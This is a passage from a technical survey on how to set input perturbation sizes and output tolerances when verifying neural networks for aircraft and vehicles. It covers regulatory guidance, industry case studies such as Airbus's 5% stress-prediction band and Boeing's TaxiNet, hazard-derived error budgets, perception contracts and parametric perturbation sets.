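Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA handles early applications, before final rules, through special conditions built on the concept paper's objectives. The FAA, the US regulator, agrees on acceptable evidence with each applicant in an issue paper. The paper describes EASA's guidance as including resilience to "small input perturbations or noise" in robustness, but gives no number for "small". In both systems, the applicant and the regulator would have to agree on the perturbation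 size for each project.

### AMLAS and the AI Act

AMLAS, published by the University of York in 2021, is guidance on building an assurance argument for a machine learning component. It comes closer than the other documents to a method for choosing a radius. Developers start from the safety requirements of the whole system, derive requirements for the component, including robustness requirements, and justify the result. In its worked example, a car has to detect pedestrians, and the robustness requirements cover conditions such as lighting and the pedestrian's pose. Under AMLAS, a radius should therefore come from the system's safety requirements, but a developer still has to convert a range of lighting into a change in pixel values.

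Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include the level of robustness the provider tested. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, but EU aviation rules must take its requirements into account.

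CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness to support Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Providers who follow such a standard can gain a legal presumption that they comply with the Act, so they would have a strong reason to use any radius it set. But the Act covers products as different as recruitment software and medical devices, and no single radius could suit all of them. The standard will probably have to leave the value to the provider or to standards for particular products.

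| Document | Status | What it provides on perturbation size |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published in 2021 | Methods for finding an achieved radius |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in August 2023 | A method for proving robustness over a domain that the user describes |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published in March 2024; Issue 3 out for comment by June 2026 | Issue 2: a duty to state acceptable levels and verify them |
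| ARP6983 / ED-324 | In preparation in September 2025 | 2023 outline: a duty to verify stability |
| AMLAS | Published in 2021 | A procedure for deriving robustness requirements, and a duty to justify them |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In force; high-risk duties not yet applicable | A duty to reach an "appropriate" level |
| European standard on robustness | In preparation | Not settled |

### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

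Projects in which regulators and manufacturers worked through real examples show how engineers choose perturbation sizes in practice. ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, published its report in April 2023. Its example is a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong value does not reach a pilot in flight.

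In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe how Collins verified this kind of estimator. They turned requirements such as stability into mathematical properties. A property that should hold for all inputs is too hard to check directly, so they replaced it with local properties at the points of the test dataset. They left bounding the resulting error to future work.

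EASA's public summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, lists stability and robustness among the demonstrated properties but gives no perturbation sizes. The closest public figures come from the verification competition VNN-COMP, where Collins entered the same use case, according to Cofer. The entry is the component-life benchmark, whose perturbations of 5% to 40% are unexplained. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) already included those figures, but ForMuLA may not have used exactly the same values.

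The number of perturbed inputs, which ranges from 2 to 16 in this benchmark, also needs justification. The estimator reads a window of successive measurements. An electrical spike might corrupt two of them, which such a limit can represent. But a miscalibrated sensor shifts all of its readings in the window. If the window holds 40 readings from that sensor, a specification that perturbs only 16 inputs does not cover the fault, even if each input can change by 40%.

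Like most of the ACAS Xu properties, some properties in the same benchmark do not use a radius. Ladner and colleagues describe these as "if-then" properties that give ranges for certain inputs and require the predicted life to stay within an expected range.

### MLEAP and disturbances described in operational terms

EASA's next project on the subject, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that says it edits ISO/IEC standards on AI robustness. Numalis presented the project's robustness task, which aimed to align EASA's concepts with those of ISO/IEC 24029. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), includes a disclaimer that it gives the contractors' opinion and does not commit EASA.

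MLEAP used three aviation examples, and the contractors described each one's disturbances in terms of operating conditions. One example is a system that transcribes spoken instructions from air traffic controllers. Its target is a word error rate of 10%, whatever the background noise, accent or speed of speech. For noise, the EASA slides list a PESQ score of 3.8 as accepted. PESQ is a standard measure of how close degraded speech is to a clean recording. Higher scores mean a closer match, and the maximum is about 4.5.

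A minimum PESQ score defines a perturbation set by separating the degraded versions of a recording that the system must handle from those it need not. An advantage of the score is that it is related to what a listener hears. But two noises with the same score can differ greatly in the sound wave, so nobody can simply convert a minimum of 3.8 into an L∞ radius for a verifier. Justifying that minimum would require recordings from control rooms and cockpits to measure how often real noise pushes speech below it.

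Another MLEAP example is the detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of an aircraft's skin. The slides limit the photographs to "acceptable lighting and blur conditions" and note that outdoor weather can affect both. A verifier needs a number in place of "acceptable". For blur, that number could be the distance in pixels over which a sharp edge spreads, measured on photographs that inspectors consider usable.

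The *MLEAP Final Report* by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues also distinguishes image perturbations at the pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels. A radius of 8 grey levels applies at the pixel level and does not limit how much of a dent a ladder may hide, which is a change at the object or scene level. A single number for "robustness" therefore does not show which of these levels it covers.

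In the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, a network replaces large tables of precomputed advice, and the spacing of the table entries suggests a radius. If neighbouring entries are 500 feet apart on the distance axis, a radius of 250 feet around each entry leaves no gaps along that axis. This radius would support a claim about inputs between the entries, but it would not cover the error of a tracking sensor that can be wrong by 400 feet, because the spacing is unrelated to the sensor's accuracy.

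### The 5% band at Airbus

The aircraft maker Airbus has published a specification that includes its numbers and at least a brief reason for them. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested networks that estimate stress in an aircraft's structure. Each network predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads, all in normalised units, and replaces a simulation that is too slow for routine use. Airlines could use these predictions to plan maintenance around the stress each aircraft has undergone. The tested networks were research prototypes.

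In their specification, every load x may vary within a band of 5% of its own size:

x − 0.05|x| ≤ x′ ≤ x + 0.05|x|.

The output tolerance allows the predicted stress f(x) to change by at most 1 if it is between −10 and 10, and by at most 5% of its value otherwise. A plot of the permitted outputs looks like a bow tie, narrow around zero and widening on both sides.

Ducoffe and colleagues say the values came from the judgement of aircraft structures experts who helped develop the maintenance system. They chose the same percentage for inputs and outputs and the same limits for all 81 stresses, and expected the experts to refine them later. Expert judgement is a better reason for choosing a value than the difficulty of a benchmark, because the people who set the limits know what the stresses are for. An assessor would still want to see what the experts based 5% on, such as how accurately Airbus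 can reconstruct loads from flight data.

The researchers tested 1,000 points representing the operating domain. They attacked each point, tried a quick proof where the attack failed, and used a slow but exact method on the rest. For a network trained for 500 passes through the data, the attack found violations of the specification at 448 points. The quick proof showed that the network was stable at 529 points, and the exact method showed the same for the last 23. Every point was resolved, so the network was stable at exactly 55.2% of them. A network trained for only 2 passes was stable at 55.8%.

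A point fails if any of the 81 stresses leaves its limits. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) reports that most outputs were robust and about 40% of them caused the problems. The Airbus team kept the band at 5% and changed the training instead, so the radius was not fitted to what the network could pass. One method, certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds during training, lowered the attack success rate by 5–10% on models that each predicted one of the five most problematic stresses.

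The failures at nearly half the points may not all be network errors, because even a perfect network can violate this specification. Suppose a stress equals the difference between two opposing loads of 100 and 80. The stress is 20, so its 5% tolerance is 1. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the correct stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29. A network that predicts this exactly still fails, because its output has changed by 9. Comparing the network with the original simulation at the failing inputs would show which, if any, of the Airbus failures are real errors.

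The output limits also jump at a predicted stress of 10. A prediction of 9 may change by 1, but a prediction of 11 may change by only 5%, or 0.55, and the tolerance returns to 1 only when the stress reaches 20. Moving the border from 10 to 20 would remove the jump, since 5% of 20 is 1.

### Why a percentage fails near zero

The Airbus output rule has a fixed tolerance near zero, but the input rule does not. If a load is exactly zero, 5% of it is also zero, so the specification does not let it vary.

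Suppose a sensor measures loads from −200 to 200 kilonewtons (kN) and its reading can be wrong by up to 2 kN anywhere in that range. The table compares that error with a radius of 5% of the reading.

| Reading (kN) | Radius at 5% (kN) | Radius divided by sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 |

Below 40 kN, the radius is smaller than the sensor's error, so a proof does not cover some realistic inputs. Above 40 kN, the radius is larger than the error, so the network has to withstand changes that the sensor cannot cause. If the readings are spread evenly over the range, a fifth of them fall below 40 kN.

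Many instruments have a fixed error a plus an error proportional to the reading, r|x|. A radius of p|x| covers both when

p|x| ≥ a + r|x|, which means |x| ≥ a / (p − r),

as long as p is larger than r. With a = 2 kN, r = 1% and p = 5%, the rule covers the error only from 50 kN upwards. A larger percentage moves the threshold closer to zero without removing it. Covering the 2 kN error at a reading of 4 kN takes a percentage of 50%, and at 200 kN that allows a change of 100 kN.

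A network can pass the percentage rule and still fail under a real sensor error. Suppose it computes x₁ + 3x₂ at loads of 100 kN and 1 kN. The output is 103, with a tolerance of 5.15. Under the 5% rule the loads can change by up to 5 kN and 0.05 kN, so the output changes by at most 5 + 0.15 = 5.15 and the network passes. But if the second load is wrong by the sensor's 2 kN and the first is exact, the output changes by 6, which exceeds the tolerance. The rule misses this failure because it covers errors of only up to 0.05 kN in the second load.

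The position of zero on a scale is often arbitrary, so a radius set as a percentage of the reading is arbitrary too. At 20 °C, a 5% radius is 1 degree, but the same temperature is 293 kelvin, and 5% of that is 14.7 degrees. Compass headings of 2° and 358° are 4° apart, but a 5% radius is 0.1° for the first and 17.9° for the second. The sensor is equally accurate in either temperature unit and at both headings, so the radius should be the same within each pair.

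Normalisation can also move zero. If the loads on a part average 100 kN with a standard deviation of 20 kN, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the average load into 0. A band of 5% of the normalised value then has no width at 100 kN, where 5% of the physical load would be 5 kN. At 140 kN the normalised value is 2, and 5% of it corresponds to 2 kN instead of 7 kN, so the specification is weakest at the most typical loads. Anyone who writes a percentage rule has to apply it before normalisation or work out what it means in physical units.

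A percentage of the reading does fit an error that grows in proportion to the reading, such as a wrong scale factor in an amplifier. For an instrument with both fixed and proportional errors, the radius can follow the instrument's error formula, a + r|x|. With the values above, the radius is 2 kN at zero, 2.5 kN at 50 kN and 4 kN at 200 kN. A simpler rule takes the larger of a fixed minimum and a percentage of the reading. The larger of 2.5 kN and 5% of the reading would cover the error over the whole range, but at 200 kN it allows a change of 10 kN where the error is at most 4 kN.

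## Starting from the hazard analysis

The Airbus experts set both their input band and their output limit at 5%, although the two numbers need different evidence. The range of a load depends on flights and sensors, while the acceptable error in a predicted stress depends on what happens to the aircraft if an airline relies on a wrong prediction. Hazard analysis, the study of how a system could cause harm, provides the evidence for the output limit. It also determines how often a disturbance may exceed the range that the specification covers, but it does not determine the input radius.

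### From a hazard to a robustness specification

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft with a wheel off the taxiway. A safety requirement limits the hazard, for example by setting a very low maximum rate at which the wheels may leave the taxiway. Engineers then divide the permitted error among the parts of the system. If a neural network estimates the aircraft's position, its share is a maximum error in metres. The network has some error even on undisturbed images, and the output tolerance δ is the additional error that a disturbance may cause before the total exceeds this maximum. Engineers derive the coverage probability from the permitted rate. It is the fraction of operating cases whose real disturbance must fall inside the perturbation set.

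The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) assumes that requirements for the aircraft system come from the industry's existing development and safety assessment processes. It calls for evidence that the learned component does not contribute to aircraft-level failures and that the model inside it is robust to disturbed inputs. It does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, so a coverage probability has to come from the safety team's own assessment.

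### The taxiing aircraft

In an invented example, an aircraft steers itself along a taxiway using a camera. Its neural network takes a greyscale image of 128 brightness values and returns one number, the aircraft's lateral distance from the centreline in metres. A controller uses this number to steer the aircraft back towards the centreline.

The hazard is that an outer wheel leaves the pavement. The taxiway is 15 m wide and the outer wheels are 9 m apart, so an aircraft on the centreline has (15 − 9)/2 = 3 m to spare on each side. Steering error takes 1.0 m of this, because the controller cannot hold the aircraft exactly where it aims. The network's ordinary error, which it makes even on undisturbed images, takes another 0.8 m. The output tolerance is what remains:

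δ = 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 m.

To see why this remainder is the δ of local robustness, let p be the true distance from the centreline, x₀ an undisturbed image taken there, and x a disturbed image taken at the same place. Then

|F(x) − p| ≤ |F(x) − F(x₀)| + |F(x₀) − p| ≤ 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 m,

and the steering error brings the total to 3.0 m. A verifier can prove the 1.2 m. The 0.8 m needs a separate test against measured positions.

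Suppose the safety assessment allows the disturbance to exceed the assumed range in 1 frame out of 10,000, which gives a coverage probability of 99.99%. At 10 frames a second, such a frame occurs about once every 17 minutes. The proof does not apply to that frame, so the estimate may be wrong by any amount. However, a single frame lasts only a tenth of a second, which is too short for a heavy aircraft to drift three metres sideways.

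The team has to set the 0.8 m in advance as a limit on the network's error on undisturbed images, not as an average. If the error exceeds that limit in 1 frame out of 100, the error budget fails 100 times as often as the assessment allows for disturbances, even if the network passes every robustness check.

### Why the hazard does not give the radius

The specification for the taxiing aircraft now has an output tolerance and a coverage probability, but the radius is still blank:

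for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, |F(x) − F(x₀)| ≤ 1.2 m.

The required radius is the smallest one that contains the disturbance in 99.99% of frames. The hazard analysis affects it only through that coverage probability. Measurements of the camera and the airfield are needed to find how much an image changes when a cloud passes or the camera warms up, which doesn't depend on the width of the taxiway.

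| Change to the example | Output tolerance | Coverage probability | Required radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 m | 99.99% | To be measured |
| Taxiway is 14 m wide | 0.7 m | 99.99% | Unchanged |
| Limit on ordinary error is 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 99.99% | Unchanged |
| Assessment allows 1 frame in 100,000 | 1.2 m | 99.999% | Larger |
| Camera is less noisy | 1.2 m | 99.99% | Smaller |

The severity of a hazard determines how often the sensor error may exceed the radius, and the sensor's measured errors then determine the radius. Suppose a load sensor's error exceeds 2 kN in 1 reading out of 100 and 3 kN in 1 out of 10,000. If the hazard is minor and the assessment tolerates 1 exceedance in 100, the radius is 2 kN. If the hazard is serious and the assessment tolerates only 1 in 10,000, the radius is 3 kN. A common error is to set the radius directly from the severity, for example by doubling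 it to 4 kN because the hazard is serious. No measurement supports that figure. A team that uses it may reject a good network over errors that the sensor almost never makes, and with a worse sensor 4 kN might be too small.

The opposite error is to start from the output tolerance and search for the largest input change that keeps the estimate within 1.2 m, which gives the radius the network achieves rather than the one it is required to meet.

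### What the budget assumes

The calculation of 1.2 m adds the errors linearly, as if the steering error, the ordinary error and the effect of the disturbance all pushed the aircraft towards the same edge. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. That would give √(1.0² + 0.8² + δ²) = 3.0 and a tolerance of about 2.7 m, more than twice as large. The larger tolerance would be hard to defend here because the errors may have a common cause. For example, a camera bracket bent to one side biases every estimate in the same direction. Linear addition is the cautious choice, but it sets a stricter requirement for the network.

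The budget also assumes that an estimation error becomes an equal position error. If the network's estimate is 1 m left of the aircraft's true position, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft 1 m right of the centreline. The assumption is reasonable for a steady error, but a controller that overshoots could turn 1 m of estimation error into 1.5 m of displacement. The budget would then be 1.0 + 1.5 × (0.8 + δ) = 3.0, and δ would fall to 0.53 m.

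The figure of 1 frame in 10,000 rests on the assumption that exceedances do not cluster. If frames were independent, the chance that 20 given frames in a row, or two seconds of taxiing, all fell outside the assumed range would be 1 in 10⁸⁰. A lasting fault breaks this assumption. If a drop of dirty water sits on the lens for five minutes and pushes every frame outside the range, it produces 3,000 bad frames in a row. If this happens once in 833 hours of taxiing, or 30 million frames, the average is still 1 in 10,000. The requirement is met, but the aircraft may have steered off the pavement within the first few seconds of the fault. With taxi runs of 15 minutes, such a fault would occur in about 1 run out of 3,300.

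A requirement for lasting faults therefore has to count events instead of frames, for example by limiting the number of taxi runs with more than one second of disturbance beyond the range. The team can meet this requirement by enlarging the perturbation set to include the fault or by adding a monitor that detects a dirty lens and stops the aircraft.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can use a model of the controller and the vehicle to calculate the effect of an estimation error instead of assuming that it causes an equal position error. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated electric car that uses a camera to follow its lane. The network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. The car is unsafe when it is more than 2 m from the centre.

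They first divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells, for example 0.3 m by 3 degrees. For each cell they generated at least 300 images and fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values, which captures any consistent bias. An optimiser then looked for the nearest dangerous estimate, meaning the one closest to the typical estimate that would make the controller steer the car into breaking the requirement:

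r = the smallest ‖z − c(x)‖ for which f(x, g(z)) breaks the requirement.

Here x is any state in the cell, z an estimate, c(x) the typical estimate, g the controller and f the motion of the car. Every estimate closer than r to the typical one is safe. Hsieh and colleagues call r the "safe radius", but it limits the network's output, so it corresponds to δ, and using it as ε in a specification would be a mistake.

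They then measured the share of the network's actual estimates that fell inside the safe region. With the finest division into cells, this share exceeded 90% in several cells, and it was higher when the test images showed only one type of road instead of three. Near the lane centre, however, the safe radius shrank to almost zero, because they had required that the tracking error, a combination of distance and heading error, never increase from one step to the next. A car that is perfectly on course cannot meet this requirement after even the slightest wrong estimate. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem, because a centred car is in the safest place. But a team that adopted the smallest tolerance over all cells would be demanding an almost perfect network, although a centred car has 2 m to spare. The intermediate requirement therefore has to permit small drifts that do not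 bring the hazard closer.

Later work calls such a set of permitted estimates a perception contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by two conditions. Conformance requires the network's estimates to stay inside the set for all the states and environments considered. Correctness requires the closed loop to meet the safety requirement whichever estimates from the set occur. If both hold, the system is safe. Researchers have used such contracts to prove that a car stays within its lane (*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, 2026).

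Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated camera-guided aircraft landing from 2.3 km out, varying the ambient light and the angle of the sun. When the contract was too loose to guarantee a safe landing, their algorithm removed difficult lighting conditions and tried again. After 12 rounds, the contract guaranteed a safe landing, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed to it. The aircraft stayed within its limits in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but broke them in 8 of 10 landings under the removed conditions. One of the removed regions had nearly normal ambient light, but glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its reference points.

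This algorithm returns the range of lighting the system can handle, so the range resembles an achieved radius. An airline that needs to land in glare outside that range cannot treat the range as its requirement. It has to improve the system or stop using it in those conditions.

The share of exceptions also matters. Li and colleagues aimed for 90% conformance, which lets 1 estimate in 10 fall outside the contract. For a permitted gap of 0.01 between the measured and the true share, and a 0.1% chance of being wrong, their formula calls for about 34,000 samples:

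n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²).

To show 99.99% in the same way, the gap could be at most 0.0001, which would take about 345 million samples. A test designed for rare events needs about 69,000 independent samples with no exceptions among them. The samples also have to come from the same mix of conditions as real operation. Li and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, and Hsieh and colleagues warn for the same reason against reading the shares they report as probabilities that the system is safe.

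These contracts give the permitted error as a function of the vehicle's true position, which the controller does not know while driving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead computes an error bound from the estimate itself. A controller can then allow for that error, for example by keeping further from an edge when the bound is wide. In the taxiing example, the controller could use less of the 3 m margin when the estimates are reliable.

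### Closed-loop analysis of a real taxiing system

Boeing has developed an experimental taxiing system that resembles the invented aircraft. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the distance from the centreline and the heading error from colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed the system against two limits derived from the taxiway's dimensions. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and must not turn more than 35 degrees.

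They replaced the camera and the network with a table of frequencies. From 11,108 labelled images, they counted how often the network reported each position for each true position, with positions grouped into five zones from far left to far right. A program then combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. A team could use such a calculation in reverse, starting from a tolerable rate of leaving the taxiway to find how frequent bad estimates may be.

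The table shows that the ordinary error varies with the aircraft's position. The network identified the correct zone for 84% of the images taken near the centreline. For the 1,027 images taken in the far left and far right zones, it was correct for 32% and reported the centreline for another 30%. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the good performance on the centreline to training data that mostly showed the aircraft there. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports a similar pattern in simulated taxiing, where the vision network caused more safety violations near the edges of the runway.

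The invented aircraft's 0.8 m limit on ordinary error therefore has to hold both on the centreline and near the edge of the taxiway, where a mistake is most dangerous. TaxiNet's average error was 1.185 m. Even if no error exceeded that average, the invented aircraft would have only about 0.8 m of tolerance left for disturbances.

The calculation draws every estimate independently from the table, so, like the figure of 1 frame in 10,000, it assumes that errors don't cluster. But low sun or a dirty lens can cause the same wrong estimate many times in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the independence assumption and call relaxing it a challenge for future research.

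It also affects a safeguard they tested, a run-time check that accepted 82.1% of the images. Using only the accepted images made the estimates more accurate and lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a fixed number of rejections, 10 in their model. If rejections were independent, 10 in a row would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. In fog, the check might reject every image, so the system would abort far more often than calculated. These aborts are an inconvenience if the aircraft stops safely. A lasting fault that the check misses is more dangerous, because the error recurs with every new image.

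The frequencies are estimated from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probability. Within a two-hour time limit they could do this for only 4 steps, while the simpler calculation without intervals handled 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. Both step counts are far below the thousands in a taxi run at 10 frames a second.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) also takes its TaxiNet limits from the taxiway's dimensions. According to Li and colleagues, its method finds the weakest assumption about the network under which the rest of the system stays safe. The method doesn't use the network itself, so the team can write this assumption down as a requirement before training starts.

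### Requirements based on human performance

A car-recognition network has no steering controller of its own to analyse, and it outputs a label instead of a distance. For such tasks, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) proposes using people as the standard. A change to an image that does not affect a person's answer should not affect the network's.

Hu and colleagues started from a published checklist of computer vision hazards and selected eight image changes that correspond to entries on it, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. They scored the size of each change from 0, if people cannot see it or it improves the image, towards 1, where almost none of the original visual information is left. About 2,000 people viewed images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each type of change, Hu and colleagues found the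 point on the scale at which people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. The network has to tolerate changes below that point.

| Type of change | Limit for ImageNet photographs | Limit for CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The limits are lower for CIFAR-10, whose small images already look blurred. They therefore apply only to images like those tested, and a team with a different camera would have to repeat the experiment. With few participants, only a large drop in accuracy is statistically significant, so the tolerated range is wider than it would be with many.

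None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some fell only slightly short. ResNet50 recognised cars with 99.53% accuracy on the original images and 99.08% on images with noise within the tolerated range. These figures are averages over random changes, so they do not establish local robustness.

The human limits define the input side of the specification, meaning the changes a network ought to withstand. They do not measure how often frost of a given severity occurs, so they cannot supply a coverage probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the likely severity depends on where the system operates, and that heavy snow matters less for a car in the tropics. The human standard can also be too low for the hazard. If pilots regularly misjudge their position in dense fog, an assessor may want the system to recognise the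 fog and stop, even though it performs as well as a pilot.

### When there is no usable model of the closed loop

Perception contracts and closed-loop analysis need equations for the controller and the vehicle, and a definition of an unsafe state. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, had difficulty with both the equations and the definition. They studied centimetre-sized drones that glide like the seeds of the Javan cucumber, in which a small network shifts the centre of mass every half second. The drone has no lane or runway to leave, so they defined safety as staying close to a target path. Ideally, they wanted to prove that from any starting state the drone would eventually stay within a fixed distance of that path for the rest of its flight.

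No available tool could check this. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, cannot handle the differential equations that describe the flight, and CORA, a tool for analysing moving systems, cannot handle unlimited time. The equations were so complex that CORA could run only on a simplified version. Even then, the set of positions the drone might reach usually grew exponentially after a few steps, unless Kessler and colleagues split the starting set into small pieces. They therefore divided the problem into two simpler tasks, one of which examines only the network, not the drone's motion.

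A property of the network alone can limit how much its command changes when its input changes. But without linking the command to the drone's motion, we can't tell whether a given limit keeps the drone within one metre of its path or within ten. The output tolerance is then as unjustified as an unexplained radius.

An experiment can replace part of the missing model. Engineers can add a known error to the position estimate, in a simulator or on a test vehicle with plenty of room, and measure how far the vehicle strays. For the taxiing aircraft, they could add 2.0 m to every estimate on a wide, empty apron and check that the aircraft settles no more than 3.0 m from the line, including its steering error. If it strays 3.5 m, the 1.2 m budget is too large. They would have to repeat the test at different speeds, in crosswinds and with intermittent errors, because a successful run supports the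 budget only under the conditions tested.

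## Naming the sources of variation and choosing the shape of the set

The taxiing aircraft has an output tolerance of 1.2 m and a coverage probability of 99.99%, but its team can't measure a radius before deciding what the radius limits. Suppose a cloud dims the scene by a fifth. A pixel value of 200 drops to 160, and a value of 50 drops to 40. If no pixel is brighter than 200, an L∞ ball needs a radius of 40 grey levels to contain the dimmed image. If the set is instead a range of brightness factors around 1, it needs a radius of 0.2. Both radii describe the same dimming, so readers need to know the shape of the set to interpret either one.

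The shape also determines which unreal images the set contains. In an L∞ ball of radius 40, each of the 128 brightness values can independently rise or fall by up to 40, so the asphalt can brighten while the painted line beside it darkens, which clouds don't cause. If the network fails on such an image, the team may reject the network because of an input the camera will never produce.

### From sources to shapes

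An analyst can start by listing everything that could make the recorded input differ from the nominal one, then choose the simplest set that matches how each source changes the input.

| Source | Set that fits |
|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Box with equal sides, or an L2 ball |
| Rounding to whole grey levels | Box with equal sides and a radius of half a grey level |
| Calibration drift | Separate sensors: box with its own width per input. One camera: range of a gain or an offset |
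| Exposure and passing clouds | Range of one brightness factor |
| Vibration and misalignment | Range of camera angles, positions or blur lengths |
| Weather | Uniform haze: range of one contrast factor. Rain or snow: outputs of a generative model |
| Compression | Box with its own width per frequency |
| Deliberate attacker | Whatever the attacker is able to change |

The L∞ ball is a box with equal sides. It fits when every input has the same unit and the same error limit. An estimator that reads a temperature and a pressure needs a separate width for each, and a camera whose noise grows with the amount of light needs a separate width for each pixel.

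For random noise, the corners of a box are a problem because independent errors almost never reach their limits together. Suppose an image has 100 values, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1 grey level. The L2 size of the noise is usually close to √100 = 10. A box that allows 4 grey levels per value has corners with an L2 size of 40. An L2 ball of radius 14 contains nearly all the real noise and excludes those corners, but it allows one pixel to change by 14 on its own. Many verifiers accept only a lower and an upper bound per input, so using an L2 ball also limits the choice of verifier.

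JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more heavily for the fine ones. The error in each strength is at most half a rounding step, so the natural perturbation set is a box over the pattern strengths, with a separate width for each pattern.

Uniform haze mixes every pixel value x₀ with the haze's brightness a, giving x = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·a. As the haze thickens, t falls from 1 towards 0. If a is fixed, the hazy version of a given image depends only on t. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so the far end of a taxiway would need a smaller t than the pavement just ahead of the aircraft.

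### A brightness factor and residual noise

Let g be a brightness gain and e the residual noise, which includes sensor noise, rounding and anything else that the gain does not capture. The perturbed image is

x = g·x₀ + e, with 1 − γ ≤ g ≤ 1 + γ and −η ≤ eᵢ ≤ η for every pixel i.

This set has two radii, γ for the gain and η for the residual. The residual is necessary because without it the set would be a line of perfectly rescaled copies of x₀, and practically no real photograph lies exactly on that line.

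The nominal image x₀ is a known photograph, so its pixel values are constants. Each perturbed value is then a constant times g, plus eᵢ. This is a weighted sum, which is what an ordinary network layer computes. For the three-input network from the first section, with x₀ = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), the sums are

x₁ = 0.50g + e₁, x₂ = 0.20g + e₂, x₃ = 0.80g + e₃.

Engineers place these sums in front of the network as an extra first layer. The combined network has four inputs (g, e₁, e₂ and e₃), and the specification becomes a box over them, which any verifier accepts. The combined version of the taxiing network would have 129 inputs, one for the gain and 128 for the residuals.

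Suppose the gain g varies by up to 10% (γ = 0.1) and each residual eᵢ by up to η = 0.01. The margin of label A over label B is 1.9g + 3e₁ − 2e₂ + e₃ − 1.6. It is smallest at g = 0.9 with the least favourable noise, where it equals 1.71 − 0.06 − 1.6 = 0.05, so label A wins everywhere in the set. If the set is instead a box around the pixel values, large enough to contain the same images, label A no longer wins everywhere.

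| Set | Limits | Smallest margin | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box with equal sides | 0.09 for every value | −0.24 | Falsified |
| Box with its own width per value | 0.06, 0.03, 0.09 | −0.03 | Falsified |
| Gain and residual | γ = 0.1, η = 0.01 | 0.05 | Verified |

The counterexample in the second box is (0.44, 0.23, 0.71), where A scores 2.47 and B scores 2.50. It darkens the first and third values and brightens the second. No single gain can do this when the residual is at most 0.01.

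The extra layer also makes the search easier. A crude tool that bounds each score separately gives A a lower bound of 2.47 and B an upper bound of 2.62. These bounds overlap, so the result is unresolved. If engineers split the range of g at 0.93 and 1.02, the same tool proves all three pieces. Splitting the range of one parameter takes much less computation than splitting the ranges of thousands of pixels.

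Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, built layers of this kind for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness with contrast, and rotation. The layers keep a value z between 0 and 1 by computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), where ReLU, which verifiers already handle, replaces negative numbers with zero. With these layers, the same verifiers could certify ranges around 100 to 1,000 times larger than when they converted each change into a ball of pixel values. Splitting the parameter range enlarged the certified ranges by a further 100–300%.

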